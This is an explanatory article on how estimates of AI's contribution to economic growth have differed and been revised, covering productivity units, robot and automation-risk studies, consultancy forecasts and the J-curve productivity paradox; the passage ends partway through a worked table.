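# How forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth changed, 2016–2026

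## What an AI growth forecast measures and how two can be compared

A forecast of AI's effect on economic growth is an estimate of how much more an economy will produce because people and firms use artificial intelligence. Consultancies, banks, academic economists, international organisations and AI companies have published widely differing estimates since about 2016. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) put the range, for forecasts published since the launch of ChatGPT, at 0.1 to 30 percent of extra growth a year over the next decade. The estimates differ partly because forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do and how quickly firms will adopt it, and partly because they measure different quantities over different periods.

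### Output, labour productivity and total factor productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year. Growth figures normally exclude price increases. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. GDP growth is roughly growth in labour productivity plus growth in hours, so a technology that put many people out of work could raise labour productivity much more than GDP. Labour productivity across the G7 countries grew by an average of 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, according to Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) data cited by the economics blog Conversable Economist.

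Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If an accounting firm closes its clients' books faster with the same staff and computers, its TFP has risen. If it closes them faster because it bought better computers, its labour productivity has risen, but its TFP may not have. The OECD's *Identifying the Main Drivers of Productivity Growth* explains that more capital per worker usually raises labour productivity, while TFP takes capital into account.

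A gain in TFP usually becomes a larger gain in labour productivity, because it makes investment more attractive. Economists often write output as

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where A is TFP, K is capital and L is hours worked. The exponents are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. Suppose AI raises A by 1 percent. Output per hour rises by 1 percent at once. Each machine and office now also yields 1 percent more than before, so firms add capital, and they go on adding it until capital has grown in step with output. With the ratio of capital to output back at its old value, output per hour is proportional to A^(3/2), and the 1 percent gain in TFP has turned into about 1.5 percent of labour productivity.

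Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, economists at the OECD, used this long-run multiplier of 1.5 in *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024) to convert other people's TFP predictions to labour productivity. In *Miracle or Myth* (2024), they estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States over ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth, which is the same ratio.

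The multiplier of 1.5 is an approximation. It would be 1.7 if labour received 60 percent of income, the share that *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses for the United States. The full effect also takes time. The paper assumes that capital will not have fully adjusted by 2030, so part of the gain goes to the owners of existing capital as a higher return. Over five or six years, 1.5 is probably too high.

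Forecasts that nearly agree can seem to disagree if TFP is not converted to labour productivity. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) estimates AI's effect on productivity growth over the next decade in two ways. It gets 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year by analogy with electrification in Europe and the computer boom in the United States, and 0.68 by adding up cost savings on individual tasks. The first estimate is in labour productivity and the second is in TFP. Multiplying 0.68 by 1.5 to convert it to labour productivity gives about 1.0, which is well within the historical range.

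### Levels, rates and percentage points

If growth goes from 2 to 3 percent a year, it rises by one percentage point (pp) but also by 50 percent, so "percent" alone is a poor unit for a change in a growth rate. In a 2023 Goldman Sachs report, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) could add about 1.5 pp a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years. In September 2025, Alex Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. The Goldman estimate is about ten times as large because it adds 1.5 pp to growth each year for ten years, while Arnon's 1.5 percent is the total gain by 2035.

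Arnon's figure is a change in the level of output, while Goldman's is a change in its yearly growth. A gain of g a year for n years raises the level by (1 + g)^n − 1, and a total gain of G over n years is equivalent to (1 + G)^(1/n) − 1 a year. Simply multiplying or dividing by the number of years is nearly as accurate when the gain is small, but very inaccurate when it is large. For example, 1.3 pp a year for ten years gives 13 percent by multiplication and just under 14 percent with compounding.

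The same formulas apply to claims about doubling. To double in 15 years, income must grow by 4.7 percent a year, since 2^(1/15) is 1.047. An economy that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, and so double in 35 years, would need AI to add 2.7 percentage points to annual growth.

A growth rate may also describe a single year or an average over several years. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, US GDP grows by 15.4 percent a year in 2030 but by an average of only 6.9 percent a year from 2024 to 2030, because nearly all of the acceleration comes after 2027. The average comes from their GDP index, which rises from 100 in 2024 to 149.3 in 2030. The same scenario includes a TFP gain of 13.4 percent over six years, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison of forecasts, converts to 2.1 pp a year. A newspaper could therefore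 report 15.4, 6.9 or 2.1 for the same scenario.

These conversions don't show whether growth stays faster after the forecast period ends. A level effect is a one-time rise in output. Growth is faster while firms adopt the technology, then returns to its old rate, leaving the economy permanently larger. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. Aghion and Bunel treat the automation of ordinary production as a level effect, with the boost to growth ending once the whole economy has adopted AI. They expect a growth effect only from AI's help in producing new ideas, and they don't estimate its size.

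Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek combined a level effect and a growth effect in 2023. They assumed that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work makes up 60 percent of the economy, which gives a level effect of 18 percent over ten years. They then added a growth effect of 1 pp a year from faster innovation. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), a list of 14 dated forecasts, records their result as 2.8 pp a year. That figure is about right for the first decade but far too high for later years, when only the growth effect remains.

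### Forecasts, scenarios and estimates of potential

A forecast, strictly speaking, is a statement of what someone expects to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, taken between October 2025 and February 2026, of 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 specialists who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 people with a strong record in forecasting. The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year. That figure is total growth, so estimating AI's share requires subtracting a baseline, the growth expected without AI. Typical baselines from government and private forecasters are 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run, which leave an excess of 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points respectively. Even that excess may not all be due to AI, since respondents may have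 had other reasons to expect faster growth than those forecasters did.

A scenario is the outcome that follows from stated assumptions, with no claim about how likely they are. Korinek and colleagues give three scenarios, without probabilities, in which US GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI. Readers often mistake such results for predictions. Cunningham notes that a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI produces world growth of 30 percent a year by 2035 under its default settings, but that its lead author, Ege Erdil, wrote that he did not personally predict average growth of 30 percent in the United States over the next ten years.

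An estimate of potential is the gain that would follow if a technology worked as promised and firms adopted it widely. Goldman's 1.5 pp is such an estimate. Hatzius and colleagues left it out of the bank's baseline economic forecasts because both AI's capability and the timing of adoption were too uncertain. Seven months later the bank did include AI in its forecasts, expecting it to add 0.1 pp to US GDP growth in 2027 and 0.4 pp in 2034, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023). The 1.5 pp estimate and the later forecasts came from the same team and are compatible, because the estimate is the size of the eventual gain and the forecasts are how much of it the bank expected to see by a given year.

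### Two forecasts on one scale

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published one of the lowest estimates for the United States. He multiplied the share of work that AI will affect by the savings on that work. The MIT Stone Center gives his result as a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, which is 0.066 percent a year by the formula above, or about 0.07 pp. An earlier draft had 0.71 percent, which rounds to the same annual figure. Goldman's 1.5 pp a year of labour productivity growth would raise the level of labour productivity by 1.015^10 − 1, or 16 percent, over ten years. Before any adjustment, Goldman's annual figure is about 23 times Acemoglu's.

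Acemoglu forecasts total factor productivity (TFP), so his figure must be multiplied to convert it to labour productivity. The result is 0.1 percentage points a year, or 1 percent over the decade, which reduces the gap between the two forecasts to a factor of 15.

The two ten-year periods also start at different times. Acemoglu counted from 2024, while Hatzius and colleagues counted from when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. They noted that electric motors and personal computers took about 20 years from invention to reach that level of adoption. They also calculated that the annual boost would be roughly half as large if the gains took 20 years to arrive instead of ten, and a third as large if they took 30.

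A fairer comparison for the years to 2034 uses Goldman's actual forecast. If the boost to annual growth rises in a straight line from 0.1 pp in 2027 to 0.4 pp in 2034, it adds up to about 2 percent of GDP. Acemoglu forecasts a gain of about 1 percent in labour productivity over nearly the same years, which is also about 1 percent of GDP if hours worked do not change. The two forecasts then differ by a factor of about two instead of 23. Acemoglu and Goldman still disagree about how much AI can do, but most of the gain in the Goldman estimate comes after 2034, a period for which Acemoglu gave no number.

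Forecasts also depend on the country, although both of these estimates are for the United States. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, applied one method to seven countries and estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and the United Kingdom, compared with 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. The gap comes from differences in the mix of industries and in expected adoption. A European forecast may therefore be lower than an American one even if the forecasters agree about AI.

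### Revisions and new estimates

A revision is a later number from the same forecaster for the same quantity. The OECD economists' estimates of AI's contribution to US TFP growth are a fairly good example. Their range was 0.25 to 0.6 pp a year in November 2024 and around 0.3 to 0.7 pp in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), a review article that also drew on related studies. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) then put the contribution at up to 0.9 pp in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, so the top of the range rose by half in under two years.

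Mixing units can hide or exaggerate that rise. The November 2024 range also topped out at 0.9 when stated as labour productivity, so a reader who overlooked the units would see no change by 2026. A reader who compared the 2024 range of 0.25–0.6, which is in TFP, with the G7 study's 0.4–1.3, which is in labour productivity, would wrongly conclude that the OECD had doubled its estimate within a year. Cunningham lists these two ranges in one column, headed "Annual Excess Growth". In labour productivity terms, the US range went from 0.4–0.9 to 0.4–1.3.

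The average of all published forecasts can also move without any forecaster changing their mind. Cunningham's list has three entries for 2023 and five for 2025. With each range replaced by its midpoint, the median falls from 1.5 to 0.3, while the mean rises from about 1.6 to 6.3 because the 2025 entries include Epoch AI's 30 percent. None of the 2023 forecasters appears in the 2025 entries, so both changes come entirely from new authors with new methods.

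Some new forecasts are not new evidence, because they rely on earlier estimates. In 2024, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published a high forecast, but they had assumed a productivity gain of 1.5 percentage points a year based on the Goldman and the Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimates. A 2025 International Monetary Fund study of Europe used Acemoglu's adoption rate and cost saving and, like him, arrived at a low figure.

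The table gives twelve forecasts in their original units, starting with the first in Cunningham's list. The rows for Baily and co-authors, Acemoglu, Epoch AI and the Penn Wharton Budget Model are based on that list.

| Date | Forecaster | Quantity | Horizon | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | Hatzius and colleagues (Goldman Sachs) | US labour productivity growth | Ten years from widespread adoption | +1.5 pp a year (range 0.3 to 3.0) |
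| May 2023 | Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | Productivity, level and growth | Ten years for the level effect | +18% in level, then +1 pp a year |
| Oct 2023 | Goldman Sachs, in Advisor Perspectives | US GDP growth | The year 2034 | +0.4 pp |
| Apr 2024 | Acemoglu | US TFP | Ten years | At most +0.71% in total, 0.07 pp a year |
| June 2024 | Aghion and Bunel | TFP growth | Ten years | +0.68 pp a year (range 0.07 to 1.24) |
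| Nov 2024 | Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | US TFP growth | Ten years | +0.25 to 0.6 pp a year |
| Mar 2025 | Epoch AI | World output growth | By 2035 | 30% a year in total |
| June 2025 | Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | US and UK labour productivity growth | Ten years | +0.4 to 1.3 pp a year |
| Sept 2025 | Penn Wharton Budget Model | US productivity and GDP, level | To 2035 | +1.5% in total |
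| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute survey | US GDP growth | Around 2030 | 2.5% a year in total |
| 2026 | Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | US TFP growth | Ten years | Up to +0.9 pp a year |
| Sept 2026 | Korinek and colleagues | US GDP, level | 2030 | +1.6%, +8.3% or +32.4% |

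## Industrial robots and the first AI growth estimates

Consultancies published their first large figures for AI's effect on growth in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Few firms used AI then, so nobody could measure its effect on their output. Economists who wanted evidence on automation turned to industrial robots, because factories had used them for decades and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, had collected figures on deliveries by country and industry. According to *Robots at Work?* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, 2021), economists had mostly relied on indirect signs of automation, such as how much routine work a job involved, before the IFR's figures became one of the most widely used sources on the subject.

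*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) gives the International Federation of Robotics' definition of an industrial robot: a machine that is automatically controlled, reprogrammable and multipurpose. Machines that weld, paint or pack goods can qualify, but elevators and textile looms do not because each has only one use. The definition allows comparisons across countries and years, but it excludes software, so evidence about robots applies to AI only by analogy.

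### The effect of robots on productivity

Graetz and Michaels (2015) pointed out in *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* that nobody had systematically studied the effects robots were already having on the economy. They combined the IFR's figures with economic data on 14 industries in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007. Most of the industries were in manufacturing, with a few others such as agriculture and utilities. For each industry, they compared the change in robot density, the number of robots per million hours worked, with the change in productivity.

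The final version of *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) estimated that the increased use of robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which makes output per hour about 5 percent higher after 14 years. It also found that robots raised total factor productivity and lowered prices, with no significant effect on total hours worked.

Industries that bought many robots might have become more productive anyway, for example because they were also investing heavily in other equipment. To separate cause from correlation, Graetz and Michaels used two instrumental variables, which are meant to predict robot purchases but affect productivity only through those purchases. One was the share of an industry's hours that went to occupations robots could later replace. The other was the share of its tasks that involved reaching and handling, which are typical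 robot movements. They took both from US data for 1980, so events after 1993 could not have influenced them.

Bekhtiar and colleagues re-ran the analysis with the original code and found that the result depended on comparing manufacturing with industries that had almost no robots. Manufacturing industries added an average of 1.97 robots per million hours worked between 1993 and 2007, while the other industries added 0.08. With only manufacturing included, the coefficient linking robots to labour productivity in the simplest regression fell from 0.66 to 0.02. Manufacturing differs from farming and education in many ways besides robot use, and any of those differences could have produced the larger coefficient.

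Graetz and Michaels' measure of robot adoption made this worse. They ranked industries by the change in robot density and used the rank instead of the change itself. The median industry added 0.087 more robots per million hours than the one at the 5th percentile, and the industry at the 95th percentile added 7.8 more than the median. These gaps count as equal in the ranking, although the second is about 90 times the first. The instruments were also flawed. Within manufacturing, industries with more reaching and handling bought fewer robots, the opposite of what the method requires.

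The productivity effect reappeared within manufacturing once Bekhtiar and colleagues controlled for the workforce's age and share of women. Firms tend to buy robots where middle-aged workers are becoming scarce. If an ageing workforce also slows productivity growth, a calculation that ignores age will understate robots' contribution. A later version of *Robots at Work?* compared only manufacturing and mining industries and found an effect on labour productivity about half the original size. A similar reduction in the figure of 0.36 would leave roughly 0.2 percentage points a year.

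Bekhtiar and colleagues found no significant effect for 2008 to 2015. That result is weaker than it looks, because they could not adjust the later data for age and sex, and without those adjustments they had found no significant effect within manufacturing for the earlier period either. Robots probably raised productivity in the industries that used them, but the estimate of 0.36 is closer to the top of the plausible range than to the middle.

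### The effect of robots on employment

Acemoglu and Restrepo used the same IFR figures to study jobs and wages in the United States. They compared commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. Nobody had counted robots in each zone, so they calculated its exposure to robots from the industries it had before the robots arrived:

exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (the industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

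Suppose car makers add ten robots per thousand workers and other industries add none. A town where a fifth of the jobs are in car plants then has an exposure of two robots per thousand workers, and a town without car plants has an exposure of zero.

American car makers might have bought robots because of problems, such as bad labour relations, that could have cost jobs even without robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured the spread of robots in each industry from European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. American labour disputes cannot explain why European factories automated. The method would still fail if a shock such as Chinese competition hit the same industries on both continents and led them to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for import competition and other trends, and found that the exposed zones had not done unusually badly from 1970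 to 1990.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population that was employed by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent. The national effects are smaller because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and from the profits. Using a model of trade between zones, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that employment fell nationally by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 percent. An earlier draft of *Robots and Jobs* gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points and 0.25 to 0.5 percent. The national figures depend more on the model than the local ones do, because the data allow comparisons between zones but not between the United States with and without robots.

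The study's estimate of job losses helps show how much of a productivity gain reaches GDP, which the study did not estimate. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. At 3.3 jobs lost per robot, this reduced employment by about 0.3 percent over the period, or 0.02 percent a year. That is much smaller than even the halved productivity estimate of 0.2 points a year. Robots could therefore harm particular towns and lower wages while raising national output by nearly as much as they raised output per hour.

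### Jobs at risk

Robot data covered only machines that already existed. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University wanted to know which jobs machine learning and more mobile robots might take over next. There was no historical data on the effects of those technologies, so for *The Future of Employment* (2013) they asked experts.

Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable only if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data. Frey and Osborne then described each occupation by nine features from a US government database, including finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. An algorithm learned how the features related to the labels and gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations with a probability above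 70 percent employed 47 percent of American workers, or about 65 million people.

Frey and Osborne trained the algorithm on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This shows that the experts had labelled similar jobs in similar ways, but not that they were right about what computers would be able to do.

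Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of jobs were potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". This was not a forecast of job losses, because they left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and did not estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but only 24 percent of these clerks worked without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople the probability was 92 percent, and only 4 percent worked without either.

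Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which workers reported their tasks. They estimated how those tasks, and traits such as education and income, were related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation, and then predicted a new probability for each worker. Only 9 percent of American workers had a probability above 70 percent. The average for 21 countries was also 9 percent, and the share ranged from 6 percent in South Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

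In *Automation and the future of work* (2018), Osborne and Frey replied that estimates of automation risk should not use workers' sex, education or income as inputs. Using them makes a taxi driver with a doctorate appear safer from self-driving cars than a colleague without one. They also doubted that tasks vary much among, say, truck drivers, and argued that firms simplify work to suit new machines, as farms did for the tractor. Arntz and colleagues have a stronger case for bookkeepers and salespeople, who themselves report that much of their work involves other people.

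Much of the gap between 9 and 47 percent comes from counting only the jobs above a cutoff. Frey and Osborne's method gives most occupations a probability of automation near 0 or 100 percent, while the method of Arntz and colleagues moves many of them toward the middle. A job whose probability falls from 90 to 65 percent is no longer counted, though it is still more likely than not to be automated. Frey and Osborne noted the same pattern in a later OECD study, which found only 14 percent of jobs at high risk but gave the median job a 48 percent probability of automation.

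Estimating economic growth from either share also requires knowing how much automating each task would save and when firms would automate it. Forecasters later added both to lists of tasks to turn exposure into growth estimates. The first published estimates of AI's total economic effect used simpler assumptions.

### Accenture's new factor of production

In a 2016 press release, *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate*, Accenture announced that AI could double growth in 12 developed economies by 2035 and raise labour productivity by up to 40 percent. Accenture had produced the estimates with the economic advisers Frontier Economics. Purdy and Daugherty explain the approach in *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*. They added AI as a separate input beside capital and labour, rather than treating it as a rise in total factor productivity, as economists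 usually treat a new technology. This input is a "capital-labor hybrid" that does work as people do but that firms can accumulate like machines.

Most of the projected gain comes from treating AI as a new factor of production. Without AI, the US economy was projected to produce $23.8 trillion in 2035. If AI worked only through TFP, it would add $0.9 trillion, or 3.8 percent. Counting it as a factor of production as well added another $7.4 trillion, for a total gain of 35 percent. Over the 19 years from 2016, AI would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in the TFP case and about 1.6 in the full case. In Purdy and Daugherty's figures for the United Kingdom, TFP likewise accounts for only $78 billion of an $814 billion gain.

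If software could do whole jobs, an economy could grow by accumulating artificial workers, without waiting for people to be born and trained. The gain would depend on how many of these workers existed by 2035 and how much of a person's work each one did. Purdy and Daugherty illustrated the idea with examples from firms, such as a hotel robot that had made more than 11,000 deliveries to guests. Such examples show that the technology works somewhere, but they don't measure how much an economy's output rises with each additional unit of AI.

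The 35 percent figure is an estimate of potential, because it also assumed wide adoption. Purdy and Daugherty compared a baseline with a "steady state" in which the economy had already absorbed AI, and chose 2035 to allow time for this. In its own summary, *The scope and potential economic impact of artificial intelligence*, Frontier Economics wrote that labour productivity could rise by at least 25 percent in the leading countries "if adoption of these technologies takes hold firmly".

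The predicted doubling of growth applied only to 2035, and not to every country. US growth was forecast to rise from 2.6 to 4.6 percent, Japan's from 0.8 to 2.7 percent and Italy's from 1.0 to 1.8 percent.

### PwC and the McKinsey Global Institute

In *Sizing the Prize*, the accounting and consulting firm PwC (2017) estimated that AI could make world GDP up to 14 percent higher in 2030, a gain of $15.7 trillion. It used a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations in which firms and households across many industries and regions respond to one another through prices. Such a model can trace how cheaper production in one industry affects others, but the modellers must supply an estimate of how much cheaper AI will make production.

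Productivity gains made up $6.6 trillion of PwC's total. The other $9.1 trillion would come from consumers buying more because AI made products better and more personal. The consumer part is harder to check. A better film recommendation may please a viewer without adding to measured GDP, and higher demand raises output only if firms can produce more. Productivity gains alone would add a little over 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, instead of about 1.0.

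In *A Future That Works* (2017), the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, divided about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities and judged which of them existing technology could perform. Both robots and software counted as automation. About half of all working time went to activities that firms could in principle automate, though fewer than 5 percent of occupations consisted entirely of such activities. In McKinsey's middle scenario, half of the work activities of 2017 would be automated by about 2055, give or take 20 years, which would add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points a year to global productivity growth.

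To estimate growth from its analysis of work activities, McKinsey assumed that displaced workers would find other jobs and be as productive in them as before. Acemoglu and Restrepo criticised this kind of study, along with Frey and Osborne's, for ignoring how other industries and occupations respond to automation. They found that employment and wages fell in the places most exposed to robots, so not everyone moved to an equally good job. But the job losses were small nationally, so McKinsey's assumption about displaced workers probably matters less for total output than its timetable for automation does.

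In *Notes from the AI Frontier* (2018), McKinsey modelled adoption directly. It assumed that about 70 percent of companies would use at least one type of AI by 2030, with adoption slow at first and faster later. It estimated that AI would add about $13 trillion to output by 2030, or 1.2 percentage points a year to GDP growth. McKinsey compared this with the effects of earlier technologies, including robots, whose contribution it put at about 0.4 points a year, close to the estimate by Graetz and Michaels.

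The table shows the early totals as annual figures, with the robot study for comparison. The figures for Accenture and PwC are converted from the published gains in the level of output.

| Estimate | What AI or robots affect | Period | Added growth, pp a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graetz and Michaels, robots | Labour productivity, 17 countries | 1993–2007 | 0.36 |
| Accenture, TFP only | US output | 2016–2035 | 0.2 |
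| Accenture, AI as a new factor | US output | 2016–2035 | 1.6 |
| PwC | World GDP | 2017–2030 | Up to 1.0 |
| McKinsey, 2017 | World productivity | To 2065 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| McKinsey, 2018 | World GDP | To 2030 | 1.2 |

Apart from Accenture's TFP case, the AI totals are roughly two to four and a half times the robot figure. The higher totals could still be right, because software differs from robots in ways that matter for growth.

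### Where the analogy with robots fails

Robots do a narrow range of physical work. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, car makers use 38 percent of them, and makers of electronics, plastics, chemicals and metal products use another 32 percent. Software can do parts of the work in almost any office, so a forecaster who applies the estimate for robots to AI will tend to underestimate AI's effect.

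Even forecasters who expected AI to spread beyond factories misjudged which jobs it would affect. Frey and Osborne placed mathematicians, engineers and most people in the arts and media at low risk of automation, because their work required originality. They expected drivers and warehouse workers to be among the first affected. AI has since become good at writing, programming and mathematics, while many physical jobs have remained hard to automate. A growth estimate based on their 2013 list would leave out much of the skilled, well-paid work that AI can now speed up.

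A firm that wants twice as many robots must pay roughly twice as much, but it can give an AI program to a second employee for much less, even though the program uses computing power each time it runs. This is another reason to expect a larger gain from AI than from robots. The difference is smaller than the price of the machines suggests, because about two-thirds of the cost of robots goes to specialists who install, program and maintain them, and AI needs similar work before it can use a firm's records and follow its procedures.

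Part of the increase in output per hour from robots comes from added capital rather than total factor productivity (TFP). If AI's low cost per copy means it needs less equipment than robots for the same increase, more of that increase would come from TFP. A forecast based on the TFP effect of robots would then underestimate the TFP effect of AI.

Robots spread slowly. Their number in the United States and western Europe rose fourfold between 1993 and 2007, or about 10 percent a year, but American firms added only one robot per thousand workers. Office software needs no factory floor and can reach millions of workers within months, so forecasts for the next five or ten years are likely to be too low if they assume AI will spread at the pace of robots. That pace is a poor guide to the eventual gain, because a technology that spreads in five years may save no more labour per task than one that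 takes 30.

The historical figure could be too high for AI because factories first bought robots for repetitive jobs with large savings, such as welding car bodies. AI can be used for a wider range of tasks, but on many of them it saves only a few minutes or someone must check the result. If the average saving per task is a third of what robots achieved, AI must affect three times as much work to have the same effect on productivity.

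## The productivity paradox and the J-curve

While consultancies were forecasting that AI would sharply raise growth, official statistics showed productivity growth slowing. Labour productivity in the United States grew by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half the 2.8 percent of 1995 to 2004. Productivity growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries with OECD figures. AI improved quickly over the same years. On ImageNet, a set of photographs used to test image recognition, the best systems' error rate fell from over 30 percent in 2010 to under 5 percent in 2016, about the human rate.

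*Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019), first presented in 2017, compared this puzzle to one the economist Robert Solow had described in 1987, when he remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

The puzzle mattered for forecasts because a forecaster could extrapolate from either the technology or the productivity statistics. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, relied on the statistics. Between 2016 and 2017 it cut its ten-year forecast of labour productivity growth from 1.8 to 1.5 percent a year, a difference that lowers GDP by about 3 percent after ten years.

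### Four explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered four explanations: false hopes, mismeasurement, concentrated gains and implementation lags.

Hopes for AI may have been too high. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that researchers would largely solve artificial intelligence within a generation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by estimating the gains from two uses of AI. If self-driving vehicles let 1.5 million people do the work of America's 3.5 million drivers, 120 million private-sector workers could produce what 122 million did before, raising labour productivity by 1.7 percent. Replacing 60 percent of the 2.2 million call-centre workers would add about 1 percent. Spread over ten years, the two changes would add a little under 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Both estimates assume that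 the technology works, so they don't show that hopes for it are realistic.

Statisticians might also have missed gains that people already enjoyed. Many people spend hours a day on social networks that are free to use and so add little to GDP. But statisticians missed many benefits of earlier technologies too, so mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if they now miss more than they used to. Four studies using different data and methods concluded that it was not the main cause.

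Under the concentrated-gains explanation, a few firms profit from AI while others waste effort trying to take those profits. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were targeted advertising and automated trading, where one firm's gain is partly another's loss. The productivity gap between leading and average firms had also widened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted this evidence but doubted that firms wasted enough effort to cancel the economy-wide gains.

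They favoured implementation lags, the delay between a technology's arrival and its effect on measured productivity. A long enough lag could explain why productivity growth was as slow as the statistics showed, even if AI was as promising as the technologists believed.

### Why the lags are long

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that firms use across the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Such technologies take time to affect productivity because firms need years to buy enough of the new equipment and must also work out how to reorganise around it.

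Computers did not reach about 5 percent of American firms' equipment until the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. In 1919 about half of American factories still had no electric power, some 30 years after the shift to alternating current began. The first factories to electrify mostly replaced only their central power source. The larger gains came when managers gave every machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and run assembly lines.

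Reorganising is also expensive. Firms that install large planning systems almost always spend several times more on training and redesigning their work than on the hardware and software. A 2003 study by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the productivity gains from a firm's computer investments kept growing for about seven years. Software's rapid spread shortens the delay before firms adopt it but does little to speed up reorganisation, since a bank or hospital may need as long as ever to change how its staff work.

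American productivity growth has followed a similar pattern in two eras since 1890. After electric motors and combustion engines arrived, productivity grew slowly for about 25 years, sped up from 1915 to 1924, slowed until 1932, and then grew by 2.7 percent a year from 1933 to 1940. In the computer era, it again grew slowly for about 25 years, sped up from 1995 to 2004, and then slowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that AI could bring a second acceleration in the computer era, though they did not claim that the earlier pattern was certain to repeat. The parallel is weak evidence because it rests on only two cases and the growth after 1933 was partly a recovery from the Great Depression.

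### How hidden investment bends the statistics

A lag means the gains have not happened yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argued that the statistics understate productivity growth during the lag and overstate it afterwards.

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who each settle 1,000 claims a year. For one year, ten of them stop settling claims and instead clean up old records and redesign the process so that AI can help. The other 90 settle 90,000 claims, so recorded output per worker falls by 10 percent. The ten have produced something valuable, but the accounts record only their wages. The next year all 100 return to claims and settle 1,100 each. Recorded productivity jumps by 22 percent, from 90,000 claims to 110,000, although each worker settles only 10 percent more claims than before the redesign. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly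 like the letter J.

For TFP, the error in measured growth is

measured − true = (r × K / Y) × gK − (z × I / Y) × gI

where K is the stock of unrecorded capital, such as redesigned processes and trained staff, and I is the amount firms add to it in a year. A unit of this capital costs z to create and then yields r a year. Y is recorded output, and gK and gI are the growth rates of K and I. The second term is output that firms produce but nobody counts. The first is output that comes from the hidden capital, which statisticians credit to TFP because they don't know the capital exists.

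Since K × gK is just the increase in K, and I × gI the increase in I, the error is also (r × increase in K − z × increase in I) / Y. Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrated it with an imaginary economy in which z is 0.3, r is 0.12 and output grows by 5 percent a year. Applying the formula to their figures gives these errors:

| Year | Hidden investment | Hidden capital | Recorded output | Error in TFP growth, pp |
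|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 10,500 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 80 | 105 | 11,025 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 160 | 265 | 11,576 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 220 | 485 | 12,155 | +0.07 |
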